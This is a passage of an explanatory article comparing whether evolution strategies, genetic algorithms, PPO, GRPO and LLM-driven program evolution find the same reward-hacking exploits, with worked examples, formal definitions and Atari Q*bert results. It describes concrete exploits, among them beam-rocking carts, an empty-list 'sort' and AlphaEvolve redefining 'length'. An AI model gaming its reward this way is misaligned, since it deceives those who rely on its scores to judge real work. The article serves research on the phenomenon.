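# Do different optimizers find the same exploits in the same environment?

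## What is compared: environments, optimizers and exploits

Many artificial intelligence methods propose candidate solutions, grade them with a scoring rule, and adjust their next proposals to score higher. Sometimes the highest-scoring candidate gets its score through a gap in the rule, without doing the intended task. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, and they call the behaviour an exploit. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, and the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

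Stories of this kind had long circulated among researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, and Joel Lehman and colleagues collected many of them in 2020. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, add 26 accounts from across machine learning and conclude that such surprises are a general property of complex learning systems. But these anecdotes cannot show whether two methods would have found the same exploit, because both the task and the method change from one story to the next. Answering that question requires running different methods on the same task.

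### An example task

Suppose an engineer simulates a cart that carries boxes from a shelf into a loading bay. The shelf starts with ten boxes. A light beam crosses the bay door, and the cart earns one point whenever something breaks the beam on its way in. A run ends after 600 time steps, or sooner if the shelf is empty. A cart that works as intended delivers about one box every 50 steps and finishes with 10 points.

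The cart could score much higher. After bringing the first box to the door at step 20, it could carry that box out and back in every 12 steps and finish with about 48 points. It could also stop in the doorway and rock the box back and forth across the beam every two steps, for about 290 points. Or it could ignore the boxes and repeatedly drive through the door empty.

The *environment* is the task together with its scoring rule and every setting that affects what is scored. Here that means the shelf, the simulated physics, the beam and the rule for ending each run, or episode. The ending rule matters as much as the beam, because if the engineer stopped each episode at the tenth point, rocking a box in the doorway would earn no more than delivering boxes as intended. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play Atari video games and let an episode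 continue after the player's first death, so that a strategy could span several lives. A study that ends episodes at the first death uses a different environment, even if the game is the same.

The *optimizer* is the procedure that proposes candidates and uses their scores to decide what to propose next. In the simplest case, a candidate is a *policy*, a rule that maps what the cart observes to what it does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (Majid, Saaybi and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as a function that gives each possible action a probability in each state. A neural network usually computes the policy.

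An *exploit* is a behaviour or program that scores highly while failing the purpose of the task, and a *flaw* is the gap that it uses. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make the idea formal with two rewards: the proxy, which the optimizer sees, and the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. Writing $J$ for the expected total over an episode, a proxy is therefore hackable when two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exist with

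$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

For the cart, let the true reward be the number of boxes in the bay at the end, and let the proxy be the beam count. Honest delivery scores 10 on both. Rocking scores 290 on the proxy and at most 1 on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable.

Applying the definition requires someone to say what the true reward is, and people may disagree about that outside invented examples. Krakovna and colleagues place undesirable tricks and welcome inventions on one spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell them apart. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids this difficulty by planting known exploits in its test environments, so that a program can check whether an agent used one. The resulting counts are unambiguous, but they are less informative about the flaws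 that designers leave by accident.

### One update step of each optimizer

*Evolution strategies* (ES) begin with one network, whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, the parameter vector $\theta$. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the optimizer draws $n$ vectors of random noise $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n$, adds each to $\theta$ at a small scale $\sigma$, and lets each noisy copy of the cart run a whole episode. The copies return their scores $F_i = F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i)$. The optimizer then averages the noise vectors, weighting each by its score, and moves $\theta$ in the resulting direction with step size $\alpha$:

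$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i .$$

In an example with a single parameter, four copies have noise of +1, −1, +0.5 and −0.5 and score 12, 2, 8 and 4. The sum of the scores, weighted by the noise, is 12 − 2 + 4 − 2 = 12. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the parameter rises by 0.03, because the copies with positive noise broke the beam more often. ES keeps the updated $\theta$ and discards all four copies.

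The variation here comes from *parameter noise*, which is added once, before the episode starts, so a copy that behaves oddly does so for all 600 steps. Salimans and colleagues also replace raw scores with ranks before averaging, so a copy that finds the rocking trick and scores 290 gets no more weight than a copy that comes first with 11. Chrabaszcz and colleagues use an older method, which sorts the copies by score and moves to a weighted mean of the best ones. They tried keeping between 10 and 400 of the 798 copies, found that the best number differed from game to game, and used 50 for their main comparison.

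The same step works on a *large language model* (LLM), a network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply it to models with billions of parameters, using only 30 noisy copies per step. They rescale the scores in each step to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each copy always picks its most probable next token, so every difference in score comes from the parameters.

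A *genetic algorithm* also adds noise to parameters but never averages them. The one in *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) keeps a population of about a thousand networks. The few highest-scoring networks become parents, and the algorithm builds the next generation by copying randomly chosen parents and adding fresh noise to each copy. It also carries over the best network unchanged, which it picks by testing the top ten on 30 more episodes to guard against a lucky run. Because complete networks survive, if a single cart rocks a box in the doorway, copies of its network can inherit the whole trick, whereas ES would blend its noise vector with hundreds of others. Both methods are forms of neuroevolution, the evolutionary search over neural networks.

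*Policy-gradient methods*, the main form of gradient-based reinforcement learning (RL) in the comparisons below, put the randomness in the actions, which is called *action noise*. The network gives each action a probability, the cart draws a new action at every step, and the optimizer raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The advantage, $\hat A_t$, measures how much better. It is the reward that followed the action at step $t$ minus the reward predicted by a second network, the value function. Because each step has its own advantage, the optimizer can credit the particular move that carried a box across the beam, whereas ES and the genetic algorithm have only the total reward for the episode. Some forms of ES are still close mathematical relatives of policy-gradient methods.

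Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, limits how far one round of learning can go. The optimizer runs the current policy for a stretch of steps, computes the advantages, and then adjusts the network by gradient ascent to increase

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\min\big(r_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\hat A_t\big)\big],$$

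where $r_t$ is the new probability of the chosen action divided by its old probability, and $c$ is a small constant such as 0.2. If the cart reversed in the doorway with probability 0.10 and reversing paid off, the objective gives no further gain for pushing that probability above 0.12 in the same round. After several passes over the data, PPO keeps the updated network and collects new experience with it. An exploit therefore grows over many rounds, and it can only start from actions that the current policy already takes now and then.

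Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), adapts PPO to language models and drops the value function. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. Suppose a language model writes four plans for the cart. Three deliver the boxes and score 10 each, and the fourth rocks a box in the doorway and scores 290. The exploit gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each of the other plans gets about −0.6. Those plans become less likely because the exploit raises the group's mean above their score. If the exploit had scored 29,000, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

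GRPO also subtracts a penalty for *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the one it started from. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes this penalty in GRPO's standard loss. The penalty matters when comparing exploits because behaviour that the starting model would almost never produce is penalized, however high it scores.

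*LLM-driven program evolution* varies the text of programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that keeps a database of programs and their scores. At each step, the system puts a parent program and a few others, included as inspiration, into a prompt and has a language model edit the parent. A user-supplied evaluator runs and scores the edited program, which is then stored with its score. The language model's weights don't change, so any gains are kept in the stored programs. For the cart, a candidate might be forty lines of Python that steer it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the edits are informed changes to code, guided by the parent program and human advice, rather than random noise. If the prompt contained the scoring code, the model could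 work out the beam trick by reading it, before any cart had tried it.

*Automated reward design* nests one optimizer inside another. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a language model reads the environment's source code and a task description, then writes 16 candidate reward functions. PPO trains policies on the candidates. A separate, human-provided fitness function scores the trained policies, and the best reward function goes back into the prompt with a written summary of how training went. A run has five such rounds.

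A policy in this setting can exploit either the fitness function or the reward function that the language model writes. Suppose the fitness function is the beam count, and the language model writes a reward function that rewards the cart for standing near the door with a box. A policy that just stands there exploits the written reward but breaks no beam, so selection discards that reward function. A reward function that rewards rocking in the doorway would be selected, because rocking raises the beam count, and the flaw is then in the fitness function itself. An account of exploits in this setting therefore has to identify which score the policy exploited.

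### The same flaw or the same behaviour

Suppose ES produces a cart that carries one box in and out of the bay, PPO produces a cart that rocks in the doorway, and an evolved program drives its cart through the door empty. Anyone watching the three carts would say they found different exploits, but anyone reading the scoring code would be inclined to say they found the same one, since all three collect points for breaking a beam without filling the bay.

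At the level of behaviour, the answer depends on how one describes what the cart does. Such and colleagues face this problem in an algorithm that rewards networks for acting in new ways. The algorithm needs a description of each policy's behaviour and a distance between descriptions, and both depend on the domain. Carrying and rocking may look identical if the description is the cart's final position, but they are far apart if it is the cart's path.

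Classifying exploits by the flaw they use has the same problem, because the number of flaws depends on how the environment is repaired. A practical test is to repair it and see which exploits stop working. If the engineer tags the boxes and counts each tag once, all three tricks fail together, which suggests a single flaw. If the engineer only makes the sensor ignore the empty cart, driving through empty fails but carrying and rocking still earn reward, which suggests two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses broader categories, sorting exploits by whether they act on surface features of an answer, on the judge that grades it, or on the tools, tests and logs around it. Two optimizers whose exploits match only at that level have very little in common. A shared exploit is more informative when the optimizers use the same narrow flaw, and more so when their behaviour also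 matches.

### Three grades of substrate independence

Some writers suspect that exploits come from optimization itself, regardless of what does the optimizing. This claim of *substrate independence* has three versions of different strength, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that exploits recur across *update rules*, which can be tested by training the same network in the same environment with, say, ES and PPO. A stronger claim is that they recur across *representations*, the forms a candidate can take (network weights, program text, or a plan in ordinary language). Novikov and colleagues note that, for the same problem, their system can evolve the solution itself, a function that builds it, or a search algorithm that looks for it. An experimenter could therefore change the representation while keeping the same language model and selection rule. Most comparisons change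 the update rule as well. If a PPO-trained network and an evolved program use the same flaw, the exploit recurs despite both changes, but if they use different flaws, we can't tell whether the update rule or the representation was responsible.

| Pairing, in one environment | What changes | Grade it can test |
|---|---|---|
| ES and a genetic algorithm, same network | Averaging noisy copies or copying the best | Update rules |
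| ES or a genetic algorithm and PPO, same network | Update rule; parameter noise or action noise | Update rules |
| ES and GRPO, same language model | The same, plus any KL penalty | Update rules |
| Program evolution and GRPO, both writing programs | Whether a database or the model's weights store the gains | Update rules; representations only in part |
| Program evolution and PPO or ES on a network | Program text or weights, and the update rule | Representations, if the exploits agree |
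| LLM-driven search over programs and over written plans | Form of the candidate | Representations |
| Reward design and program evolution, same final score | Whether the edited code is a reward or a controller | Representations, judged by the final score |

At the strongest grade, exploits would recur across *kinds of system*, so that an animal species under natural selection, a company under a regulation or a pupil under a marking scheme would find the same gaps as software. Krakovna and colleagues draw this parallel using the example of a student who copies homework to get the right answers. No pairing in the table reaches this grade, because every optimizer in it searches over software. A test would need people, firms or organisms to face the same scoring rule as the programs, with the same settings for what counts and when counting stops.

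## Three views of what shared exploits would show

If ES and PPO both trained the cart to rock a box in the doorway, there would be at least three ways to interpret the agreement. The *environment view* holds that the exploit comes from the beam and the ending rule, so any strong enough optimizer would find it. The *search view* holds that each optimizer is more likely to find some exploits than others, so the agreement mainly shows that rocking is one that both tend to find. The *sceptical view* holds that the comparisons made so far are not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

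### The environment view

The formal definition of reward hacking favours this view because it doesn't mention an optimizer. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. They assume nothing about how training moves through the set, and no training run has to reach those two policies.

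However, whether a proxy is hackable depends heavily on the set of policies. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each room. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, it has eight possible policies, and the proxy is unhackable because the two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. If the robot can instead clean each room with some probability, the same proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both rewards, while cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the worse policy has the higher proxy score.

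Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal case. The expected total of any reward is a weighted sum of *visit counts*, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. If each policy is a point and each reward is an arrow, a policy scores more the further its point lies along the arrow. Unless two arrows point the same way, some moves between policies go forwards along one and backwards along the other, and any policy set with volume has room for such a move. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant across policies. The same holds for sets limited to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, because those sets have volume too.

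For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that an informative, unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. The theorem could apply to Qiu and colleagues' version of ES, whose noisy copies always pick the most probable token and so range over a finite set of deterministic policies in a finite environment. It would not apply to GRPO, which samples its tokens and ranges over a continuum. But the theorem shows only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the engineer may not have chosen it. The beam count is hackable in either set, because honest delivery and rocking are both deterministic policies.

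Changing how candidates are represented can make an exploit impossible. If the candidates were programs that only choose the order in which the cart fetches boxes, none of them could make the cart rock. Hackability is therefore independent of the update rule, as the environment view requires, but it depends partly on the form that candidates take.

Many exploits use a bug in the simulated physics rather than a flaw in the scoring rule. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to these. It defines a simulator as exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality. It proves that, on any policy set with volume, this happens whenever the two rankings differ at all, unless the simulator or reality gives every policy the same value. The paper also limits how large these reversals can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator's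 transition probabilities are off by at most 0.001. If the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count, is 10, one policy cannot beat another by more than about 0.1 in the simulator and also lose to it by more than about 0.1 in reality. With a horizon of 100, the bound rises to about 10, so longer tasks leave more room for exploits whichever optimizer is used.

None of this shows that real optimizers run into exploits. For evidence that they do, defenders of the environment view can turn to experience, above all to the anecdotes collected in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). The paper argues that evolution doesn't depend on its physical medium. It occurs wherever things replicate, vary and differ in their success, so it should surprise people inside a computer as it does outside one. The surprises are so often exploits,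 the paper explains, because using a loophole in the score is often "functionally simpler" than achieving what the designer wanted.

Karl Sims, for example, rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Walking requires limbs and a controller to coordinate them, while falling requires only height, and the creatures grew tall and toppled over. Peter Krcah, using a different simulator, rewarded creatures for jumping and sometimes got motionless towers. When he instead scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, the creatures toppled head first and swung a long pole into the air. Much the same trick had appeared in two simulators under several scoring rules. Something similar happened with programs. Researchers asked GenProg, an evolutionary system for repairing software, to fix a faulty sorting program, and tested whether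 the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list counts as sorted.

These stories are weaker evidence than they look because the organizers asked for surprises and published 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions, so we don't know how many runs missed an exploit they could have found. One anecdote even suggests that different optimizers can find different exploits. A non-evolutionary optimization method had produced two families of lens designs that looked optimal. An evolutionary search then beat them by a factor of two with a design that met the formal specification but included a lens more than 20 metres thick. The anecdote doesn't say whether both searches used the same specification, but if they did, the evolutionary search exploited a flaw that the other method had missed.

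The appeal to simplicity also needs care. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They expected a well-known design that steers smoothly, but some robots spun their way to the light instead. Watson and Ficici found that spinning took up an extremely large part of the space of possible controllers, while smooth steering needed a delicate balance of settings. Spinning was not an exploit, since it achieved the intended task, but the same explanation applies to exploits. A behaviour is easy to find when it fills much of the search space, and how much it fills may vary greatly from one space to another.

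### From the best score to the score an optimizer reaches

A proxy can misrank two policies without its highest-scoring policy being an exploit. The robot's best policies on the proxy clean both the attic and the bedroom, which is worth at least 2 out of 3 to the owner. Maximizing this proxy therefore does little harm, even though it is hackable once stochastic policies are allowed.

A definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is closer to what the environment view requires. It starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. The beam count could easily meet this definition, since a clumsy cart that delivers three boxes earns more true reward than the best rocking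 cart, which delivers at most one.

Even when the best policy is an exploit, an optimizer may never find it. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues wrote proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. Nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable on a large policy set, so hackability can't explain why they saw no hacking in the other four.

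Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing a proxy reward harder eventually lowers the true reward. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states. In each, they drew a true reward at random and built proxies at varying distances from it. A planning algorithm with a full model of the environment then computed policies under increasing optimization pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell.

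Their explanation is geometric. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. At first, training on the proxy moves the policy through the interior, which also raises the true reward if the two rewards point less than 90 degrees apart. When the path hits a face, it has to turn and follow that face, which can lower the true reward. Stopping early enough prevented every such drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

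This is about half of the evidence that the environment view needs. The shape of the environment and the angle between the rewards explained the falls, and the main results held under both of the methods that Karwowski and colleagues used to apply pressure. But a planner that already knows the environment does not need to explore, so it cannot miss an exploit the way ES or PPO can. The rewards were also random, so 19.3% is not an estimate for rewards that engineers write.

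The environment view then depends heavily on what "strong enough" means. If a strong optimizer is one that scores more than any honest policy could, the claim is empty, because honest delivery earns the cart at most 10 points and any cart with 11 has already exploited the beam. A substantive version of the claim needs another measure of strength, such as the number of episodes. It would then imply that an optimizer that misses an exploit on a small budget will find it on a larger one. Some evidence supports this. Skalse and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues on Half-Cheetah, a widely studied simulated robot, in which better optimization produced a cartwheel that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

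### The search view: noise in the parameters

Defenders of the search view deny that all optimizers are after the same thing. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, made the point for ES. A finite-difference method nudges each parameter slightly to estimate which way the score rises for one particular network. ES, they argue, improves the average score of a whole cloud of noisy copies:

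$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[F(\theta+s\,\epsilon)\big],$$

where $s$ is the size of the noise, written $\sigma$ in the update rule above. In the version that they study, $s$ stays fixed, so ES cannot shrink the cloud to fit a narrow peak. It has to look for places where most of the cloud scores well. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that this averaged objective is smooth even when the underlying reward is all or nothing, as it is for an answer marked simply right or wrong.

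A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Let the score around an exploit form a Gaussian peak of height $H$ and width $w$, so that at distance $x$ from the centre it equals $H e^{-x^2/2w^2}$. Averaging over Gaussian noise of size $s$ along one direction multiplies the height at the centre by $w/\sqrt{w^2+s^2}$. Each further direction contributes the same factor, so in $n$ directions the peak keeps a height of

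$$H\left(\frac{w^2}{w^2+s^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

Take noise of size 0.5, an exploit with height 100 and width 0.1, and an honest solution with height 10 and width 5.

| Directions | Exploit after averaging | Honest solution after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.6 | 9.95 |
| 2 | 3.85 | 9.90 |
| 10 | 0.000008 | 9.51 |

The exploit still wins with one direction, loses with two, and has practically vanished with ten. An optimizer that compared single networks would select the exploit in every row, because the exploit itself always scores 100.

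But an exploit's peak need not be narrow. An exploit as wide as the honest hill would keep 99.5 of its 100 points in one direction and win easily. The search view therefore depends on the further claim that exploits are usually narrow. Qiu and colleagues make this claim for language models, arguing that a hacked solution rarely has good solutions around it. They state this outright, but they call a separate idea, that noise in the parameters smooths out a jagged reward landscape, a hypothesis still without direct evidence. The creatures that learned to fall over suggest that exploits are not usually narrow, since a tall body topples under a wide range of controllers.

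The relevant $n$ is the number of directions in which a solution is fragile. If the honest hill curved away in every parameter of a network, it too would lose half its height by about 139 directions. But ES trains networks with thousands of parameters, so most directions must matter much less than the formula assumes. Nobody knows in advance how many fragile directions an exploit has.

Averaging can also help an optimizer find an exploit, because it spreads a peak out as well as lowering it. At a distance of 0.5 from the centre, the narrow exploit adds only 0.0004 to a single network's score, so a method that follows the local slope can barely detect it. In the one-directional case, the averaged score at the same point is about 12. Lehman and colleagues saw both effects on two-dimensional test landscapes. ES with large noise stalled partway along a path that narrowed as it climbed, while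 finite differences followed the path to its end. On another landscape, ES with large noise crossed a gap of zero score to reach higher ground, but plain finite differences did not. So the search view predicts that ES will miss narrow exploits and reach some wide ones from further away, not that it will exploit less in general.

The calculation applies when ES averages raw scores. When ES uses ranks instead, as Salimans and colleagues do, a peak's height matters less than the number of copies that land on it. With the numbers above and the cloud centred on the peak, about a third of the copies would score more than 10 there in one direction, and about 9% in two.

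### The humanoid experiment and later complications

Lehman and colleagues then tested whether ES tends to find robust solutions on a harder task, in which a simulated humanoid has to run quickly without wasting energy. They trained a network with about 167,000 parameters using ES, a genetic algorithm, and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that preceded PPO. From each method, they took ten independently trained policies that scored about 6,000, a common threshold for a competent gait. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each policy, ran every copy 100 times, and divided the median copy's score by the score of the original.

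Under parameter noise of size 0.02, the size ES had trained on, the ES policies kept significantly more of their score than policies from either of the other methods (p < 0.01). The genetic algorithm is a useful control because it has the same kind of noise as ES without the averaging. It could train only with noise about a ninth as large, and its policies were less robust than ES's even under that smaller noise, so parameter noise alone doesn't produce robustness. TRPO's policies were also more robust than the genetic algorithm's, although TRPO adds no noise to the parameters. This counts against the view that evolutionary methods as a group behave differently from gradient-based ones.

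The experiment supports the first half of the search view, that optimizers with equal scores can end up in different kinds of regions of the search space. It does not directly test the second half, that they therefore find different exploits, because nobody counted exploits, even though humanoid tasks of this kind usually give a bonus for staying upright, which is an obvious candidate for a flaw.

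*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that the ES update converges to the ordinary gradient if the noise shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the number of parameters $d$ grows. The preference for wide peaks then disappears. This limit can't establish whether a single run has lost that preference, but $1/\sqrt{d}$ gives a rough scale for judging the run's noise. For the humanoid network it is about 0.0024, well below the noise of 0.02. For a language model with seven billion parameters it is about 0.000012, also well below the noise of 0.001 used in experiments on such models.

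ES can improve a language model without settling where noise does no harm, as Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and on an arithmetic game called Countdown, with 30 noisy copies per step. Partway through training, nearly every copy scored worse than the model it came from, yet that model kept improving. By the end of the Sudoku run, typical copies scored several standard deviations below it. The researchers attribute this to the large number of dimensions, which gives all the noise vectors almost the same length. Each copy therefore loses about the same amount from the curvature of the landscape, and the remaining differences between copies still show which changes would raise the score.

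This is consistent with the averaging argument, since an average can rise while staying below the score at the centre. But it contradicts the simple version of the search view, because a model trained with ES can end up at a point where noise greatly lowers its score, and that point could be an exploit.

Two optimizers can change a network's weights very differently and still produce models that behave much the same. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model with ES and with GRPO on four tasks, one after another. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but they moved the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, and ES moved them about 90 to 100 times as far. Most of the movement under ES was a random walk through directions that barely affected the task. Blending the two final models in varying proportions caused no significant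 drop in accuracy. Models with very different weights may therefore still exploit the same flaw.

### The search view: noise in the actions

Policy-gradient methods sample new random variation at each step, which favours different exploits. Suppose an exploit needs 50 exact actions in a row and the policy gets each one wrong 10% of the time. The exploit succeeds with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. If the reward is 100 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is about 0.5. A policy that does the intended task and reliably gets a reward of 10 averages about twenty times as much.

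The exploit succeeds more often as the policy becomes more certain of its actions. With an error rate of 1%, the same sequence succeeds about 60% of the time, and it outperforms the honest policy once the error rate falls below about 4.5%. Policy-gradient training can lower its own action noise by making successful actions more probable, whereas the parameter noise in this form of ES stays the same size. But by the time the action noise has fallen, the policy may have settled on honest behaviour and stopped trying the first steps of the exploit.

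Short exploits are easier for GRPO to find. If a language model gives an odd token a probability of 0.001 at every position, that token appears in nearly 10% of 100-token answers. If the token earns a high reward, GRPO will sample and reinforce it. Qiu and colleagues argue that noise at every step encourages reward hacking because it raises the chance of sampling a single hacking action. The noisy copies of the model in their own method would produce the token only if the noise made it the most probable choice.

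| Exploit | With parameter noise | With action noise |
|---|---|---|
| One odd action that pays at once | Appears only in copies that now prefer it | Turns up by chance, and training reinforces it |
| Fifty exact actions in a row | Survives if many nearby networks produce the sequence | Rarely succeeds until the policy is nearly deterministic |
| A loop that tolerates slips, such as rocking in the doorway | Survives if many nearby networks produce the loop | Survives, because a slip costs only a few points |

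The last row matters for any comparison. A cart that slips on one step in ten would still collect most of its 290 points from the beam. If many nearby networks also rock, the search view, like the environment view, predicts that ES and PPO will both find the trick.

### The sceptical view

This overlap is one of the main reasons to doubt that existing comparisons are enough to decide between the other two views. Under either view, we would expect two optimizers to share an exploit that is wide and forgiving. Only a narrow or exacting exploit can distinguish the two views, and researchers rarely measure how narrow an exploit is.

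Disagreement is no easier to interpret. If ES finds an exploit and PPO doesn't, proponents of the search view can attribute the difference to the noise, while proponents of the environment view can argue that PPO needed a longer run. Comparing budgets fairly is hard. In the humanoid experiment, each ES run used 1,000,000 episodes, each genetic algorithm run used more than 62 million episodes, and each TRPO run used about 21.5 million individual time steps. Lehman and colleagues say they can't compare these figures directly, but they judge that TRPO needed the least simulation.

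Most experiments were also designed to measure something other than shared exploits. Lehman and colleagues measured robustness, and Hoy and colleagues measured accuracy and changes in the weights. Where researchers do report exploits, the evidence can be limited. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) objects that Qiu and colleagues relied largely on a single dataset and did not thoroughly analyse how ES degrades a model as training continues. Finally, two optimizers may find the same exploits because of something other than the environment or the search method, such as shared starting weights.

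The sceptical view is easy to overstate, because imperfect comparisons can still add up, particularly if the same narrow flaw keeps turning up across different budgets, networks and research teams. An experiment could also decide between the search and environment views. One could plant two exploits with equal reward in the same environment, one much narrower than the other, then run ES with several noise sizes and PPO with several levels of action noise on a range of budgets. The search view predicts that the narrow exploit will drop out as the parameter noise grows, while the environment view predicts that longer runs will bring it back.

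### Where the views part

**Do different optimizers exploit the same flaw?** If the environment view is right, ES, PPO and program evolution should all collect points from the beam, though perhaps by different tricks. If the search view is right, some optimizers should find a trick that others miss, depending on how wide and how forgiving the trick is. Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes includes an ES run that exploited two bugs in the Atari game Q*bert. Under the environment view, reinforcement learning should also find those bugs if it is run on the same game with the same ending rule.

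If the kind of noise an optimizer uses predicts whether it exploits, ES should be less prone to narrow exploits as its noise grows, and methods that sample each action should be quicker to find exploits that take only one odd step. If exploitation depends on the budget or the strength of a penalty, the effect described by the noise calculations is real but too small to matter in practice.

A language model that edits code may search differently from random noise, because it can draw on what it knows about programs instead of finding exploits by chance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, suggests that the system's reward hacks can be especially ingenious for this reason. One user reported that it had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant. But GenProg found the empty-list exploit without a language model. The search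 method may also matter less than the set of tasks. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), the method that found the most known loopholes differed between real, synthetic and fictional regulations.

**Are the compared optimizers independent?** Agreement between two optimizers is stronger evidence when they have less else in common. If ES and GRPO start from the same language model, both inherit its tendencies, and either will easily find an exploit that is close to what the model already does. Two such runs provide more evidence than one run, but less than two independent runs would.

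## Atari games: evolution and reinforcement learning on the same titles

Researchers have run both evolution and reinforcement learning on dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. Many researchers use the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator that sends a program the screen image, takes its joystick moves and returns its points. The points came with the games, so nobody designed them as a reward for machine learning. They are still a proxy, because a program can collect them in ways that few people would call playing the game.

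### A million points in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing each cube's colour by landing on it. The player completes the round by changing every cube without being caught by an enemy. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained networks on this game and seven others: Alien, Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They wanted to see whether canonical ES, a method from the 1970s, could match OpenAI ES, the newer version from Salimans and colleagues. No code for running OpenAI ES on Atari games was public, so they wrote their own with OpenAI's help.

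Each method trained a network of about 1.7 million parameters three times per game, with 798 noisy copies of the network per step. A run took ten hours on 400 processors, which the paper labels "5 hours" because 800 processors would need half the time. Each final network then played 30 test episodes, with up to 30 idle steps at the start of each for variation. Across the 24 pairs of runs, canonical ES scored significantly higher than OpenAI ES in nine and significantly lower in seven, so the methods were about equally good overall. But on Q\*bert, one canonical run scored about twenty times as much as the best OpenAI ES run.

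| Mean Q\*bert score | Canonical ES, 1 hour | OpenAI ES, 1 hour | Canonical ES, 5 hours | OpenAI ES, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best run | 8,000 | 8,275 | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| Middle run | 6,625 | 1,400 | 16,673 | 5,075 |
| Worst run | 5,850 | 1,250 | 5,137 | 4,300 |

Canonical ES found two exploits in this game. In one, the player collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the round. It waited until a pursuing enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too, which earned enough points for an extra life. The player could then repeat the cycle, losing one life and gaining another each time. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not say which run produced this behaviour.

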